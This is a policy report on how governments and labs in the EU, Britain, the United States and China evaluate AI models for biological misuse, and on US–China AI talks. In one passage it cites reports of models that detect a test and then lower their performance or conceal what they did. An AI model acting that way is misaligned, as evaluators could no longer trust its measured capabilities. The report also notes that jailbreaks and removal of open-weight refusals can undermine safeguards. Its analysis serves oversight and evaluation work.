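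Signing the Code makes a company's dealings with the Commission easier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that for companies that follow the Code, enforcement will focus on whether they keep to it. The Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, slightly overstates the benefit when it describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

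Meta or DeepSeek would still have to evaluate any model with systemic risk that it offered in the EU. It would have to convince the Commission that its methods were adequate, but it wouldn't have to follow Appendix 3 or send the same Model Report.

### RAND's suggestions for rigorous tests

A company may struggle to tell from the Code whether a particular biological test is rigorous enough. Two months before the Code came out, researchers at RAND's European branch and its American technology policy centre published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a set of practices for achieving the same three qualities. It covers uplift studies and benchmarks in particular, and draws on established practice in fields such as statistics, psychology and biology.

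RAND sorts its suggestions into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Active Site's trial shows why it helps to consider them separately. Careful execution and documentation couldn't make up for a design that needed far more participants to finish than did.

The suggestions are not binding, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to them for guidance on uplift studies. The EU, Britain and the United States therefore at least have a common reference for such studies.

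### Voluntary testing and California's law

The British and American governments rely mainly on companies' cooperation with AISI and CAISI. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) describes a white paper in which the British government asks existing regulators to assess AI risks in their own fields instead of proposing a single law. The main American federal framework for managing AI risk, from NIST, is also voluntary.

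Voluntary testing has an advantage for biology because the evaluators work for governments that hold classified knowledge about weapons. Companies may also be more open with an institute that can't fine them. But a company can withhold a model, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. In the EU, a company that refused the Commission access for an evaluation would risk a fine.

Some American states have created duties of their own. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside evaluation or set testing standards like those in Appendix 3. Because these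 documents are public, an evaluator in London or Beijing can read them, but can't read the fuller reports that the same developers send to Brussels.

### Could EU rules create a common practice by default?

CSET suggests that the Code's Safety and Security chapter may indicate the norms that will shape what people worldwide expect of leading developers. This makes economic sense, because a company that has already built a biological test to satisfy the AI Office has little reason to pay for a different one for other markets. Since most of the leading American developers have signed the Code, European requirements could influence how they test models everywhere.

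Other organisations are already drawing on the Code. METR (2025) built a template for companies' safety frameworks that marks which passages derive from the Code. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has assessed eight developers against the Code, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares their elicitation with Appendix 3, and its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) does the same for outside testing. Chinese developers that never signed the Code can therefore still face public comparison with it.

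The Network's guidance is weaker evidence. It mentions Appendix 3 in a footnote, but builds mainly on an American draft.

Companies that share a vocabulary could still run very different tests. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research beyond that. These definitions let the requirements change as the science advances, but they work poorly where developers haven't agreed on a method. For example, the Code doesn't specify whether a virology test should use OpenAI's single-answer format or SecureBio's harder one. A company would have to defend its choice to the AI Office, but it could use a different format from its competitors and still comply.

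Confidentiality prevents some of the learning that would normally produce a common practice. If the AI Office tells one company that its biological test is inadequate, other companies, AISI and the Chinese evaluators may not find out unless that finding becomes public.

The rules also don't apply to models that developers keep out of the EU, so developers have no legal reason to follow Appendix 3 for those models. A Chinese company that serves only its home market is subject to Chinese rules, and an American company could delay or skip a European release if it found the requirements too burdensome.

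On balance, the claim is plausible for the broad process signatories follow, such as writing down threat models, using outside evaluators and recording elicitation, but much less convincing for the biological tests themselves. That could change once the EU adopts formal standards, which may be more specific. The Code is meant to serve as a stopgap until then, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. In the meantime, the AI Office could publish the features it expects of an adequate biological test, such as the answer format and the minimum number of questions, without revealing any company's results.

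## Evaluation practice in China and tests across the US–China divide

China has no equivalent of Britain's AISI or the United States' CAISI, government institutes whose main job is to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The internet regulator makes binding rules, a standards committee writes guidance, and research organisations run most of the known tests for biological risk. A foreign evaluator who wants to compare results has to deal with several bodies, and those that run the tests have no power over developers.

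| Body | What it does | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online services, including generative AI | Can enforce its rules |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | None directly, though regulators can draw on its standards |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Researches AI governance for government and industry | None |
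| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Builds AI models and tests its own and other developers' models | None |
| Concordia AI | Monitors risks from leading models and works with evaluators abroad | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links Chinese institutions that work on AI safety and represents them abroad | None |

### Guidance from the standards committee

TC260 published version 3.0 of its Framework on 14 September 2026. TC260 worked on it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

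Companies can legally ignore the Framework, but they may later meet the same ideas in a stricter form. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary, describes its contents passing into national standards, then industry rules, then company procedures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the 2025 version, interprets the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing to issue new binding laws.

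The 2025 version covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this as part of a significant change in the risks TC260 considers, and noted that the version also introduced a scheme for grading those risks.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) grades a system by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely they use it. American developers' thresholds for biological risk mostly concern what a model can do, or what harm it could add. A model that could help someone make a virus but had few users would reach a high level under a capability threshold, while its grade in China would depend on how much weight the assessor gave to the small number of users.

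TC260 also cites reports of models that detect a test and then lower their performance or conceal what they have done. If a model did this on a virology benchmark, evaluators in any country would underestimate its ability, and better reporting of the score wouldn't correct the error.

### What the binding rules test

China's main binding rules in this area are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services and the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) describes them as ways to establish labelling and safety assessment for such content. Under the Interim Measures, a company must carry out a security assessment if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

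These assessments mainly cover the answers a service gives its users. A chatbot could pass by reliably refusing prohibited political content and still be very good at troubleshooting virology experiments. Passing is therefore poor evidence about biological capability, although a company might also test for it.

China may adopt stronger rules. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI Law. The same month, the standards authorities approved a project to write a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a digest from a Chinese engineering research centre. Neither the law nor the standard was finished, and the standard could easily leave out biology.

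Official attention to biology has also been uneven. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, observed that the government's arms control white paper warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address other ways AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. TC260 had covered biological weapons in its Framework, so a foreign government would probably draw different conclusions about China's priorities depending on which document it read. The white paper's omission doesn't mean that Chinese officials are unaware of the risk.

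### Why AISI and CAISI have no single counterpart

AISI and CAISI are each part of government, employ staff who test models, and have agreements with developers for access before release. In China these features are spread across several organisations. The CAC has the authority, but its known assessments concern online services. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research laboratory with the technical staff to test models, but it also builds them, so it may test competitors' products alongside its own.

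CAICT is close to government and writes often about evaluation. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) acknowledges that AI has become harder to test and that older management methods suit it poorly. The report proposes a framework for industry that builds on CAICT's earlier ones. TC260 also has its own, so developers can choose among several Chinese frameworks, but none requires them to run a particular biological test.

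The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is the closest diplomatic counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It presents itself as their Chinese equivalent and gives them a point of contact. But it is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and does not appear to have published its own biological evaluations or to have any right to demand access to a model.

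The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance shortens its name to Beijing-AISI, but it isn't a national testing body like the British AISI. It co-led the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence".

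This is close to what NTI and Concordia AI want from their working group. It is encouraging that the contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, though none are from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) or Z.ai. The conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country, so they don't commit the contributors' employers to anything.

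Because of this division of labour, a technical agreement with Shanghai AI Laboratory could produce comparable tests without affecting what Chinese developers release. An agreement with the CAC could affect releases, but it might be negotiated without the people who understand the biology tests.

### A Chinese capability evaluation

The most substantial published example comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the lab released a framework for managing risks from frontier AI, written with Concordia AI, and then applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The lab tested models from both American and Chinese developers in seven areas, including biological and chemical risk, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-replication.

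The laboratory based its analysis on the setting in which people would use a model, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible. For each area, it then defined a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" at a level of risk it considers intolerable. A model below both lines is in the green zone, one between them is in the yellow zone, and one above the red line is in the red zone.

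No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. But for biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It added that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to say more.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached much the same position about their own models in 2025. Evaluators in both countries had tests that could show a model was good at biology, but lacked the evidence to say how dangerous that made it. The agreement is limited because Shanghai AI Laboratory set its own yellow line, and crossing it need not mean the same as reaching an American company's threshold. The result is also more than a year old, and the leading models have improved a great deal since.

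Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in November 2025, is meant to keep such findings up to date. It tracks the risks of cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm and loss of control in models from Chinese, American and European developers. It tests what each model can do and how safely it behaves, then combines the results into a risk index.

The platform's great advantage is that one organisation tests every company's models in the same way, which removes many of the differences in method that distort comparisons. The index needs more careful interpretation because a model can score badly for being very capable, having weak safeguards, or both, and these call for different responses. A regulator would do better to look at the separate scores for capability and safeguards.

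### What CAISI has tested in Chinese models

CAISI tests Chinese models without their developers' cooperation. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to do so, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI's publications from September 2025 to July 2026 contain very little about biological misuse.

| Published | Chinese models | Subjects | Biological misuse |
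|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption | No finding in the announcement |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science, mathematics and censorship | No test listed |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics | No test listed |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in the safeguard tests | General ability, cyber, agent security and safeguards | Safeguards only |
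| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber | No test listed |

The general science tests do include biology. One of them, GPQA-Diamond, has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on it, compared with 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In CAISI's earlier evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.8%, about three points below GPT-5.

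These scores provide almost no information about biological risk. They combine results from three sciences, and the best models now score too close together to distinguish. In July, CAISI measured 90.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The standard error of that 2.5-point gap is about 2.8 points, so the scores don't establish which model is better at science, let alone at troubleshooting work with viruses.

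CAISI's best-known finding about DeepSeek V4 is an estimate that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. This estimate doesn't measure biological capability either. CAISI calculated it with a simple form of item response theory, giving equal weight to five other domains, so a model could improve greatly at virology and its score would hardly change.

The lag also differs between subjects. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cyber, it was about as capable as one from February, a lag of four months. These figures don't show how far Chinese models lag in biology, if they lag at all.

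### The one published finding on biology

Of these five CAISI evaluations, only *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a result on biological misuse. CAISI asked the models a private set of sensitive biological questions and measured how often they complied and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. The other Chinese models in the safeguard evaluations were DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, so both were presumably more willing to answer than GLM-5.2.

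CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave long, confident and useless instructions could look more dangerous than one that gave a short, correct hint. The finding is about how readily the models help, and is not evidence that GLM-5.2 has more knowledge of dangerous biology than its American competitors.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including separate classifiers where the developers had set them up. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such controls, because someone who downloaded them would normally use them that way. The comparison is fair for an attacker choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model, but it can't establish how Z.ai's own online service would respond.

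Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, made less difference than one might expect, and public ones often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But CAISI notes that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether, so CAISI's results understate how easily someone could misuse the model.

CAISI's account of the biology test gives little detail by STREAM's standards. It reports the rates only in charts and describes the test in two sentences, without giving the number of questions or an example. CAISI does say that the corresponding cyber test used 30 requests and 30 public jailbreaks. It has good reason to keep the biological questions secret, but disclosing how many there were would not help an attacker.

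### An independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5

Researchers outside government have tested both the capabilities and the refusals of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released without a safety evaluation of its own. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that the model's dual-use abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

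Together with CAISI's result for Kimi K2.6, this makes it fairly likely that Kimi models of that generation refused dangerous questions less often than their American competitors did. The two evaluations used different questions and different versions of Kimi, so their refusal rates aren't directly comparable. The capability finding can't be checked against an official result, because CAISI has published no test of what any Kimi model can do in dangerous biology.

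### What outsiders can do with open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. The developers did not have to agree to the tests, and they could not change the models partway through or see the questions, which matters when a biology test is private.

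Testing a model before its weights are out is harder. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and a few days before the planned release of its weights. The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests, which they attribute to how the model was hosted. Still, the speed is impressive, and the assessment shows that the two governments can test a Chinese model together, though they have published nothing comparable on biology.

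An evaluator who has the weights also has to make technical choices that can affect the score. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to use that version to serve its customers. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. If a developer has a better prompt for biology and keeps it private, outsiders may underestimate the model.

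There is a good deal that the weights don't reveal:

- **The training data.** An outsider can't easily tell whether the developer removed dangerous biology papers, or whether the test questions were in the data.
- **The developer's own service.** It may have filters that the downloaded model lacks. CAISI warns that tests of the online versions could give different results, especially for safeguards.
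- **Internal tests.** Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. It may have run some, but nobody can find out from the weights.
- **The release decision.** The weights contain no record of what risk the company considered, or what result would have stopped it.

TC260 has a similar view of the trade-off. It warns that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models for having opaque rules and being hard for outsiders to audit.

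Most of the leading American models are closed, which puts Chinese evaluators at a disadvantage. When CAISI measured the capabilities of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, it could use them without the safeguards that normally surround each model. A Chinese evaluator can normally test only the public product, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Refusals hide a model's capabilities, so Chinese tests are likely to underestimate American models in the areas where the safeguards are strictest.

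### Whether any two results can go side by side

Evaluators in the United States and China have so far measured different things when testing AI models for biological misuse, even when the models came from the same developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory placed models in zones it defined itself, Concordia AI combines ability and safety in an index, and CAISI measured models' compliance with secret questions.

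Trust is another difficulty. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary described it as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI had chosen tests that would support this. CAISI has since tried to address such doubts by committing to a set of benchmarks before it evaluated DeepSeek V4. The choice of tests made a large difference. CAISI's results put the model level with American models released about eight months earlier, while DeepSeek's own results put the gap at about two months.

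American and Chinese results do agree in one case. CAISI repeated the developers' own GPQA-Diamond tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 to check that it had set up the models correctly, and it reproduced the scores the developers had reported. The evaluators had never worked together, but their results matched because the questions, model weights and recommended settings were all public.

The same approach could work for some biology tests. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each download GLM-5.2 and run it on LAB-Bench, the public benchmark of research tasks that the American institute used to test o1 in 2024. They would have to agree on the answer format, software tools, reasoning effort and which compressed version to run, but neither would need to share secret questions or an unreleased model. If their scores still differed, they could exchange logs of the cloning and protocol questions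 and look for the cause, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with their maths problems.

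## US–China talks on AI and biological risk

CAISI is unlikely to run a joint test with a Chinese laboratory without White House approval, so the chance of comparing results depends partly on what the two governments are willing to discuss. They have talked about AI several times but published almost nothing about biology, while specialists meeting unofficially have gone much further.

### Proposals from unofficial talks

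The most detailed proposals come from a dialogue run by INHR, a non-profit with a base in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The dialogue deals mainly with the safety of military AI. Its participants include retired generals, diplomats and people from companies. They come from the United States, China, Russia, India, Korea, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and five EU countries: France, Poland, Sweden, Denmark and Ireland.

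In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology. In December 2025 the group took 20 recommendations to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) lists 14 organisations that endorsed the recommendations. Four work in China: Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center, a biosafety centre at Tianjin University and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The others include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a British company, a Polish group and a Russian university.

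All four jurisdictions therefore have at least one endorser. But the endorsers are mostly organisations that advise on policy, whereas the NTI and Concordia AI group is for people who design and run the tests.

Five of the recommendations concern testing:

- Governments should start with tests for abilities that could lead to very serious harm worldwide, because identifying every risk from AI and biology is too hard.
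- They should require developers to run these tests regularly, and consider what must happen when a test finds a dangerous ability.
- They should oversee red-teaming of both general-purpose and biological AI models, or learn to do it themselves.
- They should develop and share best practice for standardised tests, which should cover models working together with robots and software tools.
- They should involve AI and biotechnology companies in drafting national measures, including standards for testing before release.

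The call for compulsory regular testing is the most demanding. The EU already has a similar requirement for the most capable general-purpose models, but the Chinese and American endorsers are asking for more than either of their governments now requires.

INHR also warns against confirming a danger in the laboratory if doing so could create a dangerous agent. It suggests using safe substitutes. In Active Site's trial, for example, novices tried to produce a stand-in virus. Rival states have another reason to be careful, because outsiders could easily mistake such an experiment for weapons research.

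The recommendations come with a short glossary that gives the endorsers a shared definition of a biological AI model as one trained on biological data for tasks in the life sciences. Pannu and colleagues used a broader definition, which also includes models *capable of* manipulating a lot of biological data. A general chatbot that was good with DNA sequences might meet their definition but not INHR's. The glossary does not define "safety evaluation", "red-teaming" or "capabilities of concern", although evaluators would need to agree on those terms before they could compare many of their results.

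The recommendations do not name a benchmark or set a threshold, which probably made it easier to get 14 endorsements. Members of the working group took part as individuals, and INHR notes that the text does not necessarily reflect all their views. No leading AI developer or government testing institute endorsed the recommendations. Still, a Chinese state university and a laboratory of the national academy probably would not have endorsed proposals that Beijing strongly opposed.

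INHR recommends that each government name an official technical contact for other governments on the safety of AI and biology. This could be among its most useful recommendations. In China, foreign evaluators would not have to choose between contacting the regulator and contacting the research organisations that run the tests.

Another series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together prominent scientists from China and Western countries. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions. They wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross these lines. But applying this red line requires judging what counts as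 a substantial increase, and American and Chinese evaluators have no common way to measure how much a model helps.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their access to technology. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

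The 2026 talks were instead held through the two countries' trade negotiators. In mid-September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. China's commerce ministry then announced a first dialogue on AI, held during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, which was the first under that arrangement but not the first between the governments.

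Using trade negotiators gives the talks senior backing but may not bring in the right specialists. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury, and most of China's known biological tests come from research organisations that have no obvious place in trade consultations.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House gave a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and claimed that the leaders had agreed to use that term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI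 tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign ministry kept "AI" in its name for them.

The two governments hope for different outcomes from the talks. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called them an "important pathway" and repeated China's view that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. An exchange of testing methods would fit either position because it would create no global rules and give neither government a veto.

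### What the incident channel could do for biology

The incident channel was the most concrete result of the September summit, but the governments have not published a definition of an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

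An alarming result on a biology test would not clearly fit either description. If CAISI found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a virus, nobody would have been harmed, and the model would have done what the testers asked. A real user's attempt to build a weapon with AI would fit better. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson includes deliberate attacks using AI among the incidents that the channel might cover, alongside accidents during research.

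Even so, building the channel could help evaluators. Triolo notes that each government would first need a way for its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks this would require technical staff, possibly at existing AI safety institutions. If CAISI and a Chinese counterpart employed such staff, evaluators could also contact them about puzzling test results.

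### Did biology reach the agenda?

On the American side, Bessent said after the September summit that future discussions might cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

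This is the closest either government has come to proposing official cooperation on evaluations. It did not mention biology, and "best practices" could cover anything from advice on writing prompts to a full account of how a government tests for weapons risks.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested three subjects for the November US–China dialogue: a common way to classify and grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and wider participation in AI governance. Its examples included models that escape human control and deepfakes, but not biological weapons. The commentary was not an official agenda, though its author had spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations.

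TC260's risk grades depend partly on how widely people use a system, but American developers' biological thresholds mostly do not. Negotiators would soon have to deal with this difference if either side raised biology in a discussion of risk grades.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement included this understanding. Xi called on the countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). None of these accounts mentions biological risk or the exchange on testing that Bessent had expected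 nine days earlier.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the officials' dialogue for 27 November and were still discussing the agenda and who would attend. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, so it may have taken place quietly or the governments may have postponed it. Nothing on the public record suggests that they have exchanged biological tests, results or even descriptions of their methods. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

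### The case against a treaty

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality. Lewis argues that for negotiations to succeed, the parties must see the same danger, agree that they need to deal with it, and keep the number of participants small. Fear of nuclear war, sharpened by the Cuban Missile Crisis, gave Soviet and American leaders a reason to negotiate. Lewis thinks China is worried about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development.

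Lewis wrote this in August, when he thought China was unwilling to hold serious talks with the United States. The September agreement weakens that claim only slightly, because the governments have published few details.

Some of his best arguments are about how hard it is to check compliance. Breweries use equipment that can also produce biological weapons, and it is hard to tell from a distance what a factory is making. He recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan on the basis of misleading satellite images and soil samples. A treaty limiting how states use AI in biology would be hard to verify for the same reason.

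The United States and China could check each other's evaluation scores by repeating the tests, at least for downloadable models and public questions. Neither country would need to inspect the other's laboratories or trust its promises about what it does there.

Lewis's worry about the number of participants also matters less for testing. He fears that people from outside government would turn negotiations into seminars, but evaluators need roughly that kind of discussion, because officials could hardly compare the tests without the companies and non-profits that built many of them. Ten governments have already agreed on guidance for testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, although China was not among them.

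The first condition, a shared view of the danger, matters for both kinds of agreement. Institutes can produce a score without a shared view, but they need one to interpret the score together.

Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate to slow American progress, and claims that in talks on conventional arms it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Either government could similarly propose a testing standard that favoured its own developers. A standard that measured only how a developer's own service responds would favour American companies that screen requests with classifiers, while one that measured only capability would most disadvantage the country with the strongest models. Reporting capability and safeguards separately would make such bias easier to spot.

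Lewis also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He claims that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. This leaves out Japan's plague attacks in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. His argument about the difficulty of use is more persuasive for governments, which have a lot to lose, than for the individuals and small groups that many evaluators have in mind. It is still a good reason for evaluators to ask whether AI helps with the later steps of an attack, as well as with making the agent.

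Other sceptics of a treaty see some value in talking. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But he thinks Trump is more willing to allow discussions because he is confident in the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

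The United States and China have options between exchanging testing methods and signing a treaty. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each country could write the resulting duties into its own law and have its own regulator enforce them. If both required biological tests, evaluators would have many more results to compare. Putting these requirements in place would take much longer than exchanging testing methods, and the governments could start the exchange without waiting for them.

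### How tests may look to a rival

Nathan Paxton, who works on NTI's biological programmes, argues in *Trump-Xi Summit* that what China and the United States believe about each other's intentions could increase the danger from biological weapons, regardless of what AI can do.

Paxton first argues that intent is hard to judge. The same biological tools can be used for medicine and weapons, so seeing someone use them reveals very little about what they intend. Paxton then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their perceptions, tend to assume the worst of rivals, and carry suspicion from one area into another.

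Prominent people in the United States want to preserve the country's lead in AI and keep China from sharing in the gains. Some also warn that the technology could end humanity. Paxton suggests that Chinese leaders who hear both messages may feel threatened and may suspect that the United States intends to develop biological weapons. Any precautions China took in response could then alarm the Americans. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look to the other like preparations for attack.

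The theory is well established, but the last step is speculative. Paxton writes only that Chinese leaders might draw this conclusion about American biological weapons, and offers no evidence that they have. Suspicion about AI could just as easily lead them to invest more in AI or in defences against disease.

Still, the argument applies more directly to evaluations than most of what Lewis writes about treaties. If CAISI announced that an American model could help experts design a more dangerous virus, it might intend the announcement as a warning, but officials in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether the US military had noticed the same ability. They might worry more if they did not know why CAISI ran the test, what threat it had in mind, or what safeguards followed.

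Efforts to detect misuse can create suspicion too. Paxton says Anthropic tried to judge whether users of its Claude models had harmful intentions by considering technical signs, such as work on viruses that could cause pandemics, and social ones, such as the user's country and the credibility of their institution. In one case Claude gave a user information, and the classifiers did not intervene, because the research explicitly aimed to weaken a pathogen. A company has reason to consider context when it cannot otherwise distinguish vaccine research from harmful work. But Chinese scientists may feel that American companies treat their ordinary work as suspect because of where they live.

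Bessent described the dialogue as partly a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to the problem Paxton identifies. For biology, officials could begin by explaining why they test, which kinds of attacker they have in mind, and what they require of a developer after a worrying result. They could do this without exchanging test questions or scores. Exchanging scores would be riskier because they could also reveal which country's models were better at dangerous biology.

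## What evaluators cannot share

A government may keep biological test material private to hide what its models can do, but there are other reasons. Some material is dangerous, some would stop working as a test if it leaked, and some belongs to a company or falls under a secrecy or export law. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, blacking out the dangerous part of a question protects the public, but the rest can still end up in a model's training data.

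### Dangerous questions and spoiled tests

A realistic test of dangerous knowledge usually has to contain some of that knowledge. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, explains that a test of biological or chemical risk may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons. The answers may be more dangerous than the questions, because an attacker could rely more on answers that specialists have checked than on a chatbot's guesses. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of such information hazards: details of how to acquire a weapon, details of how to carry out critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

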